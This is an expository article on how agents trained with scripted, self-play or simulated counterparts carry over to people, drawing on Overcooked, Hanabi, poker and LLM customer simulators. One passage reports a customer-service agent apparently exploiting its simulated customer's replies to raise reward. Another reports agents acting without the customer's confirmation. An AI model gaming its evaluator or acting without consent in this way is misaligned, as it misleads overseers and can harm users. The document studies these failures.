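# How behaviour learned against scripted or simulated counterparts carries over to people

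## What an agent learns from the counterparts it trains with

An AI agent that has to deal with people usually learns to do so by practising against a script, copies of itself, or a program that imitates a human player or customer, and it meets real people only afterwards. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents this way for a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for every soup they deliver. In one kitchen, the cooks walk round a ring-shaped corridor. Agents that had practised only with their own copies did very well together, having settled on one direction of travel for each part of the job. Human cooks go either way round, so the agents kept bumping into them until the person gave way.

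These agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. In the kitchen, each soup served gives both cooks 20 points. The result of this training is a policy, a rule that assigns an action (or a set of probabilities over actions) to each situation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) states the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where a factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

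When an agent shares an episode with a counterpart, its return depends on the counterpart's actions as well as its own. Let J(π, h) be the expected return of policy π with counterpart h. Training raises J(π, h) for the counterpart the agent trains with, but does not ensure a high return with any other.

Agents seldom train with people, mainly because people are slow. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) ran a version of the cooking game online at 300 steps per minute. Some of the agents that Carroll and colleagues trained needed between 5 and 11 million steps each for a single kitchen. At the online pace, each agent would need roughly 280 to 610 hours of unbroken human play. Collecting human data also costs money and raises privacy concerns, as Strouse and colleagues note. For conversational assistants, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) also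 mention safety in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, since someone would have to talk to the half-trained model.

### Five stand-ins for a person

Roughly in order of closeness to people, the training counterparts in use are scripts, self-play copies, training populations, human proxies and simulated users.

A scripted counterpart follows hand-written rules and does not learn. Examples are a simulated pedestrian who crosses whenever the nearest car is more than four seconds away, and a player that presses buttons at random. A script leaves out behaviour that its writer didn't think to include, such as a pedestrian hesitating, waving the car on and then walking anyway.

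In self-play, an agent plays both sides of the game and improves at both using only the rules and the reward, without records of human play. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, credit this method with superhuman play in chess, Go and poker. Strouse and colleagues call the resulting agents "brittle and stubborn" as collaborators, since each has only had to coordinate with itself.

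A training population is a set of different automated counterparts, from which the training program draws one for each episode. Members that train together tend to end up playing alike, so Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random start. They saved every agent at three stages: untrained, at half its final reward, and fully trained. They froze these partners and trained a new agent to find the best response to the whole collection, meaning the behaviour that scores highest with partners drawn from that collection.

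An agent trained with a population of partners gets no experience of behaviour that none of them shows. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen that stocks both onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many more moves to make there, so every partner in the population cooks onion soup. The agent therefore never trains with anyone who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes, and when it works with such a person, it spoils their soup.

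Human proxies are built from records of real play, usually by behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict what a person did in a given situation. Carroll and colleagues had about 16 human games per kitchen. Their clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other repeatedly, so the team had to add a handwritten rule that forces a random action after three steps in the same spot. Unlike people, the clones also don't adapt to their partner during a game.

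A simulated partner built from records of human play reflects the habits of the people whose games were recorded. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers proxies as "robust, cheap and reproducible" partners for testing agents at Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and depend on hints. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, point out that the human games released with that benchmark come from an online community that publishes and teaches its own system of hinting. A clone of these players is therefore a poor guide to how people play Hanabi for the first time.

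A simulated user plays the user's side of a conversation and is now usually a language model. The common kind is a role-played user, which is a general model told to act as a human user and pursue a goal. It needs no human data, but Suh and colleagues describe its turns as overly cooperative and too well structured. A fine-tuned user is a language model trained further on what real users wrote. Suh and colleagues trained one on WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and it is vaguer and reveals less information. But users of today's assistants may well write differently from the people in WildChat, who were talking to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024.

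The ranking of counterparts by closeness to people is only approximate at this end. A role-played user produces fluent human language but isn't based on records of how anyone behaved as a user. In that respect, a crude clone of Overcooked players is closer to people, because it is based on records of human play.

### How a counterpart's habits get into the agent

In a simple example from Hu and colleagues, two players each pull one of ten levers without talking, and earn 1 point if they pull the same one. Suppose an agent trains by playing with a copy of itself, and starts out equally likely to pull any lever. At some point both copies happen to pull lever 4. The reward makes each copy slightly more likely to pull it again, so another match on lever 4 also becomes more likely. By the end of training, they pull lever 4 every time and earn the full point. With a stranger who has no reason to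 prefer any lever, the same policy earns 0.1 points on average.

A learned expectation is a regularity in the partner's behaviour that the agent's own behaviour relies on, whether or not the agent represents it explicitly. For example, an agent can learn behaviour that is rewarded only if its partner pulls lever 4, without storing anything like the sentence "my partner pulls lever 4".

The reward does not distinguish good play from play that happens to suit the current partner. The learning algorithm handles the counterpart as part of the environment. Carroll and colleagues built their human proxy into the kitchen this way, and Suh and colleagues call the user the environment's transition function, the rule that turns the current situation and the agent's action into the next situation. A partner who never touches the lower of two pots is then much like a kitchen whose lower pot is broken.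 In Carroll and colleagues' two-pot kitchen, self-play agents used only the upper pot and would stand waiting for a soup from it while the human was filling the lower one.

An agent can also learn to rely on its partner to do the work. When the same team trained agents with a competent human proxy from the start, in most kitchens the agents never learned to cook well and let the proxy earn the points alone. The team fixed this by starting with self-play and introducing the proxy gradually.

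### Three ways it fails with people

One problem is that a person may use a different convention from the agent's. A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, like driving on the left or on the right, and it helps only if both sides use it. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi agents that had learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would understand straight away.

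People have their own conventions. For every card played, Fukushima and Puphal computed the chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, then compared it with how often such plays failed. When people played a card just after a colour hint about a different card, they failed 61 percentage points less often than the literal reading predicts. The most advanced agents in the comparison failed 14 points less often than predicted, and they made such plays about a tenth as often as people did. The size of this difference suggests that people are passing on information the agents never learned to read, although such a margin doesn't prove there is a convention, since a partner who merely tends to hint at playable cards also produces one. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* treats rigid conventions as a safety risk wherever people cannot adapt to them.

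A person may also create a situation that involves no convention but that the agent has never been in. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, played with trained Overcooked agents and left plates on several counters. The agents were able to do everything the next soup required, but they stood in corners or picked up and put down the same onion.

A toy game by Gessler and colleagues isolates this cause. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons. A numbered lamp lights up, odd for one animal and even for the other, and the second player has to name the animal. The choice of button doesn't matter, so the players have nothing to agree on. Guessers trained by self-play still failed with new partners, because they had learned only the lamps their own partner lit. A guesser trained with a simple script that pressed buttons at random had seen every lamp and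 answered correctly with every partner.

Finally, the agent may have learned to exploit a weakness that people lack. In an experiment in *LOGIGEN* (2026), customer-service agents trained with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer, with either very little randomness in its wording or a lot. The agent with the more predictable customer earned higher training rewards, and did so faster. Its score on retail tasks stayed high with that customer, but when another model, GPT-4.1, played the customer, the score rose until about step 600 or 700 of training and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied customer ended up scoring higher with GPT-4.1.

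*LOGIGEN* attributes this decline to "hacking", meaning that the agent had found phrasings that get extra hints or favourable replies from one particular model. That is plausible, but the curves alone do not establish it, because an agent that had only grown used to one model's way of writing would show the same decline. No people took part in the test.

Real breakdowns often mix these causes. In the ring-shaped kitchen, a clash of conventions about direction leads to a standoff that the agent never met in training, and it keeps pushing forward. The two causes need different fixes. An agent can learn to cope with a misplaced plate by training in more varied situations, but it cannot learn from that training which way around the ring a particular person is about to walk.

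### What a wrong expectation costs

The disadvantage depends on how the two sides' interests relate. In a common-payoff interaction, both sides receive the same reward, as the two cooks do. In a zero-sum interaction, one side's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. In a mixed-motive interaction, the two sides' interests only partly overlap, as with a buyer and a seller who both prefer a deal to no deal.

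Carroll and colleagues use a pair of small decision trees to show why the first two differ. In the zero-sum tree, the agent expects perfect play from its opponent, picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points, and gets 7 when the human blunders. In the common-payoff tree, it expects perfect play from its partner, picks the branch that would then yield 8, and gets 1 when the human blunders. Expecting a flawless counterpart therefore does little harm in chess, at least while the agent itself plays soundly, but a lot of harm in a cooperative kitchen task.

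The obvious measure of the damage is the transfer gap, which is the agent's score with its training counterparts minus its score with people. The raw gap reflects both how poorly the agent's training carries over to people and how skilled those people are at the task. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) had 40 people play one-minute Overcooked games with various agents, and scores were generally lower than when agents played with agents. The paper attributes this to the participants' varying experience with the game. Even an ideally prepared agent would deliver fewer soups with a beginner who is slow and forgets the plates.

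To pull the two apart one needs a reference policy, one that suits the test counterpart as well as possible. Carroll and colleagues made one by training an agent directly on the proxy that would later serve as the test partner. This "gold standard" scored less than self-play pairs did among themselves, so some of the drop was due to the proxy's own limits. Writing t for the training counterpart, h for the test counterpart and ρ for the reference policy, the raw gap splits like this:

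J(π, t) − J(π, h) = [J(π, t) − J(ρ, h)] + [J(ρ, h) − J(π, h)]

The first bracket arises because h is harder to work with than t. The second is what the agent loses by preparing for the wrong counterpart. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this kind of shortfall against a reference policy "regret".

In tests by Suh and colleagues, language-model judges gave an assistant trained with a role-played user 88.5 out of 100 when it talked to that user and 72.9 when it talked to a fine-tuned one, a raw gap of 15.6 points. An assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 82.5 with that user. With this second assistant as the reference, 6 points of the gap come from the harder user and 9.6 from the training. The 9.6 is a minimum, because another assistant might score above 82.5 with the fine-tuned user.

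Both users in this example are programs. Training a gold standard with real people is too slow and expensive, as already explained, so the practical substitute is to have several agents interact with the same pool of people and compare the agents with one another. Using more simulators instead does not settle whether behaviour carries over to people. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested its agents on nine simulated users and acknowledges that transfer to people remains untested, and that simulators from different model families may share the same biases.

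A small gap isn't always a good sign, either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compared agents trained with strong simulated users and agents trained with weak ones, who leave things unsaid. In one setting, the performance of agents trained with weak users dropped less when the user became weak, but only because they had done worse with the strong user to begin with.

People can also shrink the gap by adapting to the agent. In the most cramped of the kitchens that Carroll and colleagues built, self-play agents kept trying to take one path to the serving counter even when a person stood in it, and people learned to keep out of that corner. One participant in the study by Strouse and colleagues wrote that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". The soups still arrive and the score looks respectable, so a count of deliveries doesn't show that people are making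 these adjustments. This is a good reason to also count collisions per delivery and ask participants how smoothly the work went, as *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* does.

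## What theory predicts when the counterpart changes

An agent that trains with several counterparts learns to maximise its average return across them. Let D(h) be the share of training episodes that it spends with counterpart h. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest value of

Σ D(h) · J(π, h), summed over all counterparts h.

When an agent trains against a single script, that script has all the weight in training. In self-play, the latest copy of the agent has all the weight, so the counterpart changes as the agent learns.

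Since the counterpart acts as part of the agent's environment, one can write it into the transition rule. Suppose the agent takes action a in situation s, while the counterpart takes action b with probability h(b | s). The rules of the game turn the two actions into a next situation s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b). The agent doesn't control b, so the transition rule it faces is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ h(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b), summed over all actions b.

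The agent experiences only P, which combines the rules of the game, T, with the counterpart's habits. When a person replaces a script, T stays the same but P changes, so the agent is in effect in a new environment. This description holds only if the state s includes everything the counterpart reacts to, including the past. For example, a customer who has already had a useless answer is in a different state from one who has just arrived.

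The question about people is thus how much a policy's return can change when the transition rule differs slightly from the one it trained on. This is an old question in reinforcement learning, and Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published an answer in 2002 that researchers call the simulation lemma.

### Small differences add up over an episode

The lemma uses total variation to measure how differently two counterparts behave. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. If a simulated customer accepts an offer 60% of the time and real customers accept it 58% of the time, the total variation is 0.02.

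Suppose that the person and the training counterpart differ by at most e in every situation, and that each step pays between 0 and 1. Imagine two episodes running side by side, one with each counterpart, with the same luck in everything else. One can pair up the counterparts' random choices so that they pick the same action with probability at least 1 − e at each step. The chance that the episodes have split by step t is then at most te. Until they split they pay the same, and afterwards they differ by at most 1 per step, so the expected difference at step t is at most te. Over H steps this adds up to

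e(1 + 2 + … + H) = eH(H + 1)/2.

With e = 0.02 and 20 steps, the bound on the loss is 4.2 out of a possible 20. An agent that averages 15 with its training counterpart could average as little as 10.8 with people, even though the counterpart and people act almost alike at every step. Doubling the episode to 40 steps raises the bound to 16.4 out of 40, so the possible loss rises from 21% of the maximum to 41%.

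The sum slightly overcounts, because an episode that has already split can't split again. The chance that the two are still together after t steps is at least (1 − e)^t. Lobel and Parr (2024) use this in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* to derive a bound that gives about 3.7 in the same example. They also construct a case that reaches the bound, which shows that it can't be improved without further assumptions. Their case is like a conversation that earns 1 point per turn until the customer hangs up, and nothing afterwards. If the simulated customer never hangs up and real customers hang up with probability 0.02 each turn, the average return over 20 turns falls from 20 to 16.3.

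The same reasoning limits the regret, the part of the transfer gap that comes from preparing for the wrong counterpart. Let ρ be the best policy for people and π the best policy for the training counterpart. ρ would score at most 3.7 points lower with the training counterpart than with people. π scores at least as well as ρ with the training counterpart, and it loses at most another 3.7 points when it moves to people. So π scores at most 7.4 points below ρ with people. Lobel and Parr give this argument for any pair of environments, and it assumes that training found the best policy for the simulated environment.

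All of this describes the worst case, and in many interactions an odd action does less damage than it does with a customer who hangs up. If every step starts afresh, an odd action affects only its own step, and the difference over 20 steps is at most eH, or 0.4 points. The bound also uses the e from the situation with the largest mismatch, even if the agent never reaches that situation. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that uses the average mismatch over the situations the policy visits in the simulator. A driving agent that never meets a roundabout loses nothing from a poor model of how people behave at one. Some mismatches have no effect, as when a person fetches a plate by a different but equally quick route, and some help, as when the person is better at the task.

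The bounds provide very little information about long games. The Overcooked games of Carroll and colleagues lasted 400 steps, and with e = 0.02 even the tight bound allows a loss of 351 points out of 400. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from how one trains the simulator, since sharper analysis of the gap can add little.

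*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) gives a related result for agents trained with a population of partners. It assumes that the person's probability for every action is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the probability for at least one fixed member of the population. If C is the agent's return with its worst partner in the population, its return with the person over T steps is above C(1 − ε)^T. With ε = 0.02, this bound is two thirds of C over 20 steps, but 0.03% of C in the paper's 400-step games. The assumption is also much stricter than a limit on total variation. If the population member takes some action 1% of the time, the person has to take it between 0.98% and 1.02% of the time.

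*Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) avoids the exponent by comparing the probabilities of whole episodes instead of single actions. If two partners' episode probabilities agree within a factor of 1 ± ε, so do the returns. But partners who agree within 2% on the probability of each action can differ by up to 49% on the probability of a 20-step episode, so the assumption is harder to meet for longer episodes.

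For simulated users, e is probably much larger than 0.02. Suh and colleagues describe role-played users as nearly deterministic and people as highly random. Suppose a role-played user always gives the reply that people give half the time, which makes the total variation 0.5. If that happens at each of five turns, the maximum in their experiments, and the assistant gets one score between 0 and 1 at the end, its expected score with people could differ from its expected score with simulated users by as much as 0.97. The theory therefore rules out almost nothing, and the only way to find out how the assistant will do with people is to test it.

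### When one side's gain is the other's loss

In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent doesn't need a good model of people to protect itself against them. A minimax policy maximises the agent's worst average score over all possible opponents. That score is the value of the game, and no opponent can push the agent's average below it, whether the opponent is a script, a champion or someone pressing keys at random.

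In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. If a script plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each, the best response is to play paper every time. This wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25 per round. Against a person who always plays scissors, the same policy loses every round and averages −1. The minimax policy plays each option a third of the time and averages 0 against any opponent. It is therefore safe when the counterpart changes, but it can't exploit a weakness, even in someone who only plays rock.

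When a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria (pairs of policies in which neither player gains by changing alone), a player can take their half from any of them and the result is the same. Two agents that learned their halves separately therefore can't end up with incompatible conventions the way the lever-pullers did.

The guarantee depends on the agent having found a minimax policy, but in large games training only approximates one. Two-player limit Texas Hold'em has about 9 × 10¹⁷ game states, so researchers in the 2000s solved simplified versions that treat similar hands as the same, and an opponent could exploit whatever the simplification missed. Agents that learn by self-play can have similar weaknesses, and human players have used one to beat superhuman Go programs.

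In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling measured how badly best responses carry over in this form of poker. For each of seven poker programs, they recorded about 5 million hands, built a model of the program, and computed a best response to the model. They then played each counter-strategy against all the programs. They counted winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, so a player who always folds loses 750. The counter-strategy to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from A60, but lost an average of 472 against the other seven opponents. Although A60 was weak enough to lose by 93 to a near-equilibrium program, it beat all six counter-strategies computed for other programs.

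Even a tiny change in the opponent reduced a counter-strategy's winnings. Two of the programs came from the same method and differed only in how long the computer had run. The counter-strategy built for the first program won 75 against the second, compared with 106 for the counter-strategy built for the second.

As a compromise, Johanson and colleagues proposed the restricted Nash response. The agent prepares for an imaginary opponent that follows the model with probability p and otherwise does whatever hurts the agent most. This gives the minimax policy when p = 0 and the best response to the model when p = 1. For values in between, no other policy with the same or smaller worst-case loss wins more against the model.

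For the rock-paper-scissors script, any p between 2/3 and 8/9 gives the same policy, which plays paper two thirds of the time, rock one third, and never scissors. This policy wins 0.17 per round from the script and loses at most 0.33 per round to any opponent. A cruder compromise is to choose at random before each round between the best response and the minimax policy. If the agent chooses the best response a third of the time, its worst-case loss is the same, but it wins only half as much from the script.

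| Policy | Average per round against the script | Worst average against any opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper (best response) | +0.25 | −1 |
| Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 (restricted Nash response) | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| Weighted coin flip | +0.08 | −0.33 |
| One third each (minimax) | 0 | 0 |

In poker, Johanson and colleagues chose p so that the worst-case loss was about 100 in the simplified game. The restricted response to A60 then won 582 against A60, far less than 2,170 but six times what the near-equilibrium program won. Against the other seven opponents it averaged +7, while the near-equilibrium program averaged +51. So the agent still does worse than the near-equilibrium program when its model of the opponent is wrong, but it no longer loses heavily.

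Two years later, Johanson and Bowling (2009) found in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that the method needs a great deal of data. With a model built from fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the agent both easier to exploit and less successful against the real opponent. Records of the opponent playing itself were useless even in large numbers, because the opponent had avoided whole regions of the game and the model's predictions there were guesses. Their improved version relies on the model only in situations with enough observations. This matters for human proxies too, because people who play with each other also never reach some of the situations that an unfamiliar agent will lead them into.

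### When both sides share the payoff

When players share a payoff, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees the agent its equilibrium score with a new partner. Suppose that two players each choose A or B without talking. They get 10 points if both choose A, 8 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. An agent trains with a copy of itself, and both start by choosing at random. At first A averages 5 points and B averages 4, so both copies soon learn to choose A every time and get 10. If the agent then plays with people who choose B 70% of the time, it averages 0.3 × 10 = 3 points by choosing A, whereas it would average 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 by choosing B.

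*ConventionPlay* (2026) measures an agent's performance by dividing its return by the highest return any policy could get with the same partner. With these people, the agent that chooses A scores 3/5.6, or 54%. Like regret, this measure leaves out the gap between 5.6 and 10, which is due to how people choose.

The agent could still guarantee itself a minimum score by treating its partner as an enemy. If it chooses A four ninths of the time, it earns 4.4 points on average no matter what the partner does. But that is a poor result with people who mostly choose B, and neither self-play nor any other search for the best joint score would find this strategy. In a kitchen where the partner can block the only doorway, no strategy guarantees any soup, so planning for the worst case doesn't help.

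A human proxy helps only if it is accurate enough to lead the agent to the choice that works better with people. A is the better choice when people choose it more than four ninths (about 44%) of the time. Suppose the proxy chooses A half the time and people choose it 30% of the time. The agent settles on A, expecting 5 points, but gets 3. A proxy that chose A 40% of the time would still overestimate how often people choose it, but the agent would settle on B, so the error would not lower its score.

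It also matters whether each person chooses B 70% of the time, or 70% of people always choose B and the rest always choose A. The difference has no effect in a single round. But if each person always makes the same choice, an agent that plays many rounds with one person can learn which choice that is and adapt, so its average rises towards 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 = 8.6 per round. To learn to do this, the agent has to train with partners who differ from one another but stay consistent during an episode. It can't learn this from a single proxy that chooses B at random 70% of the time, even though that proxy matches the overall statistics perfectly.

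### Other-Play and what it assumes about people

Some mismatches come from options that are identical except for their labels. Hu and colleagues proposed a method in 2020, Other-Play, that addresses these mismatches. They intended it for zero-shot coordination, in which an agent cooperates with a partner it has never met.

"'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" uses a lever game in which two players score only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so agents from separate training runs match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. An agent trained with Other-Play practises with a copy of itself whose levers are randomly relabelled in each episode, using only relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged. It maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over these relabellings, where J is the expected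 score and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' halves of the policy.

If the agent favours lever 4, relabelling spreads its copy's choice evenly over the nine equal levers, and they match one time in nine. Relabelling can't move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever is like it. A pair that uses it scores 0.9 every time, so the agent learns to choose it. Two agents trained separately with Other-Play therefore succeed as soon as they are paired.

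In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained agents with the card colours relabelled separately for each player, a method called Other-Play. This rules out conventions like "red means play your newest card", because the partner may see the red hint as blue. Agents trained with ordinary self-play scored about 24 out of 25 with their training partners but 2.5 with agents from other runs. Other-Play raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.3. Some private conventions remained, such as one agent's use of a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works equally well under every relabelling.

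Using Other-Play with people requires someone to tell the algorithm which options are equivalent. The method also deliberately ignores labels and other clues that people use all the time. Given ten numbered levers, many people might choose number 1, and friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same landmark.

Other-Play also assumes that the partner reasons in the same way. The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if enough people also see it as the obvious meeting point. If the others spread evenly over the nine better levers, about 11% of people would need to choose it. That seems easy to reach, and an Other-Play agent did outscore a self-play agent when paired with human Hanabi players. But if the partners came from ordinary self-play, none would pull the 0.9 lever and the agent would earn nothing. An agent trained with a population of such partners would choose among the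 nine instead, so which method is better depends on the partners.

In the game with payoffs of 10 and 8, Other-Play makes no difference. A and B have different payoffs, so they aren't equivalent, and the agent settles on A as it would in self-play. But people prefer B, the option with the lower payoff, and no analysis of the rules would reveal that.

Agents that all use Other-Play can still fail to agree. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show that its objective can have several incompatible best solutions. Suppose two players choose between two identical levers twice in a row and happen to match in the first round. "Pull the same lever again" and "both switch to the other one" treat the levers alike and score equally well, but a player who repeats and a player who switches will choose different levers. Treutlein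 and colleagues repair the method with a tie-breaking rule and prove that the result is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues had posed it. They then argue that this is a reason to pose the problem differently, since strangers don't share an arbitrary rule. Most people would presumably repeat the lever that just worked, but that preference doesn't follow from the rewards.

Four years later, Gessler and colleagues tried Other-Play on new kitchens in which partners have different information. It improved some scores, but all the methods they tested did poorly in many kitchens, especially where the partners had to work out a convention during the game.

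### Mixed motives and larger groups

Neither the minimax guarantee nor Other-Play carries over to a negotiation. Suppose the agent gets 10 points and the person 6 if both choose A, the reverse if both choose B, and both get nothing if their choices differ. An agent that prepares for the worst case can guarantee itself 3.75 points, less than the 6 it would get by giving in and agreeing to B. The worst case is also unrealistic, since a person who wants a deal has no reason to ruin one to hurt the agent. The restricted Nash response has the same flaw, because the part of the opponent that doesn't follow the model is assumed to be working against the agent.

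Other-Play requires both players to maximise the same return. Here each player has its own return, and the players disagree about which outcome to aim for. Treutlein and colleagues mention such conflicting preferences as an extra difficulty that purely cooperative games don't have.

Results for separate payoffs rely on strong assumptions about the partner. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (2024) shows that an agent can commit to a mixture of strategies under which its partner does nearly as well as under the agent's intended joint plan, provided that the partner responds in its own best interest. People often don't, out of confusion, spite or a sense of fairness.

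With more than two players, the minimax guarantee fails even when the payoffs add up to zero. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who is alone in their choice pays 1 point to each of the others. If all three choose at random, each averages 0, and none of them can gain by changing alone. But if two of them always choose heads, the one who still plays at random is alone half the time and averages −1. A shared habit is enough to cause this, even if the two don't conspire. Conventions are also a problem again. "Everyone plays heads" and "everyone plays tails" are both equilibria, and a player who has learned to play tails loses 2 points a round in a group that plays heads.

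The compounding bound still applies in these games because it doesn't depend on what anyone wants, but it gets weaker as the group grows. If an agent faces five people who act independently and each differ from their training counterparts by 0.02, their combined behaviour can differ by up to 0.1 per step. Over 20 steps, the simple formula then gives a bound of 21 points, more than the 20 available. For games of alliances and bargaining, researchers have instead tried to keep the agent's own play close to recorded human behaviour.

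### What has to come from experiments

The theory assumes that the difference between people and the training counterpart is known, but that difference is hard to measure directly. A researcher may need 2,500 observations of a single situation to estimate how often people choose one of two actions in it with a standard error of one percentage point. Carroll and colleagues collected about 18,000 steps of human play per kitchen, spread over all the positions and arrangements of onions and plates that came up.

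The harm also depends on how heavily the agent relies on its model of the partner, not just on the size of the difference. In the same study, the human model predicted the real participants much less well than it predicted the proxy used in simulation. Agents trained by reinforcement learning with this model still worked better with people than self-play agents did in most kitchens. Agents that planned their moves, unlike those that learned, relied on every detail of their partner model. When they treated an equally imperfect model as exact, they sometimes got stuck and did much worse in simulation than planners with the correct model.

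People also respond to the agent they are playing with. The derivation of the bound compares two fixed ways of behaving, whereas a person may become more careful after a collision or stop cooperating with a partner who seems stupid. The derivation can cover such changes if s includes the history of the game, but the researcher then has to know how people respond to what this agent does. Recordings of people playing with one another contain few examples of such responses, and a new agent may create situations that appear in no recording.

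## Tests that swap one automated partner for another

Because tests with people are slow, researchers usually test how an agent performs with a new counterpart by pairing it with another program. They train agents with several different counterparts, test each agent with every counterpart, and record the scores in a table with a row for each training counterpart and a column for each test counterpart.

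All the scores in one column come from the same test counterpart, so comparing them shows which agent works best with it. Scores in different columns aren't comparable this way, because one counterpart may be harder to work with than another.

### Hiding part of what the customer says

*Not Every User Says It All*, published in October 2026, uses such a table to test whether agents should train with customers who leave things out. The customer is a language model, gpt-oss-120b, with a task such as returning a water bottle from its last order. Each sentence in the customer's replies has a 0, 20 or 40% chance of being replaced by a note that it was inaudible. The opening message always gets through, and the customer doesn't know which later sentences the agent missed.

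This changes only what reaches the agent, whereas a customer instructed to be vague might also have less information or a different goal. The team had first tried swapping a large customer model for a small one. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better than the other with the customer it had trained with, but this pattern was gone after eight passes.

These are the success rates, in per cent, of a model with four billion parameters (Qwen3.5-4B) on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, where the agent succeeds if the shop's database is correct at the end:

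| Trained with | Tested with full replies | 20% hidden | 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 40.5 | 32.0 |
| Full replies | 53.9 | 51.0 | 41.2 |
| 20% hidden | 45.1 | 39.2 | 40.2 |
| 40% hidden | 47.1 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

The agent trained with full replies scores 12.7 points lower when some of the customer's sentences are hidden (41.2 − 53.9 = −12.7). This test gap compares scores within one row of the table, so it includes the added difficulty of working with missing sentences. The training-condition gap compares two agents in the last column. The agent trained with 40% of sentences hidden scores 2.0 points lower than the one trained with full replies (39.2 − 41.2 = −2.0). This difference would be positive if training with hidden sentences had prepared the agent better for them.

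On ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions, the same model had a test gap of −10.9 and a training-condition gap of +0.2. Mixing all three levels during training, or hiding more sentences as training went on, didn't produce a clear gain either.

Differences of two or three points are too small to interpret here. When the team trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, three times in the same way, the resulting agents scored 75.2, 69.1 and 71.8% on the same ToolWOZ test. Even one finished agent's score varies between evaluations, because nobody can hold the simulated customer's random choices constant. A 2B agent trained with full replies scored 46.1% in its first τ²-bench evaluation and 37.3% in each of the next two. Training with full replies appeared to have a large advantage after the first evaluation, but that advantage disappeared in the repeats.

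The agents trained with full replies often went ahead without seeing the customer's answer, a problem the success rates don't show. When the program hid the customer's "yes" to a proposed action, the untrained 4B agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with full replies, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward depends only on the final database, and the training customer's answers had always arrived, so training did little to discourage acting without them.

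### Why more questions didn't help

On ToolWOZ, the team tried to get the agent to ask for whatever it missed by adding a warning to its instructions that the customer's reply might be incomplete. The agent then asked five times as often after a hidden sentence, but with 40% hidden, its success rate changed by only +1.9 points without training and −1.2 points after training with full replies.

To measure how much a well-timed question helps, the team took 150 conversations at a point where a needed detail seemed to be missing and continued each one in several ways. Restoring the customer's original words raised the average reward by 11.0 points. A single request to repeat raised it by 4.5 points, while asking each time a sentence was hidden raised it by 1.3. An audit then found that many of these conversations weren't missing a required booking detail. In the 105 that were correctly labelled,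 a single request raised the average reward by 3.0 of a possible 11.8 points.

The 4B agents also had trouble telling which booking details the customer hadn't yet given. When asked, they named 62 to 65% of the missing details, but also 53 to 58% of those they had already received. These figures rest on the same faulty labels, so they are only suggestive. Telling the agent which fields were empty improved results by only 1.5 points, so recognising a gap isn't enough if the agent then handles it badly.

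### A change in how the agent learns

The training-condition gap uses the agent trained with the test customer as its reference. If that agent learned badly, the gap can be close to zero even though there is a better way to handle hidden sentences. The same paper therefore changes the learning method.

In the standard method, GRPO, the agent attempts each task eight times, and every turn of an attempt gets the same credit, based on how that attempt scored relative to the other seven. A sensible question and a pointless repeated search therefore get equal credit if they occur in the same successful attempt. The new method, STAGPO, has the agent write a hidden note before each action, listing what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. When notes from different attempts describe the same situation, the algorithm compares what happened next.

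In the paper's worked example, three attempts reach a point where the agent is booking a restaurant but doesn't know the day. In two of them, the agent asks for the day and later succeeds. In the third, it books without knowing the day and fails. GRPO assigns a credit of −1 to every turn of the failed attempt, including the premature booking. STAGPO lowers the credit for the booking turn to −2.09.

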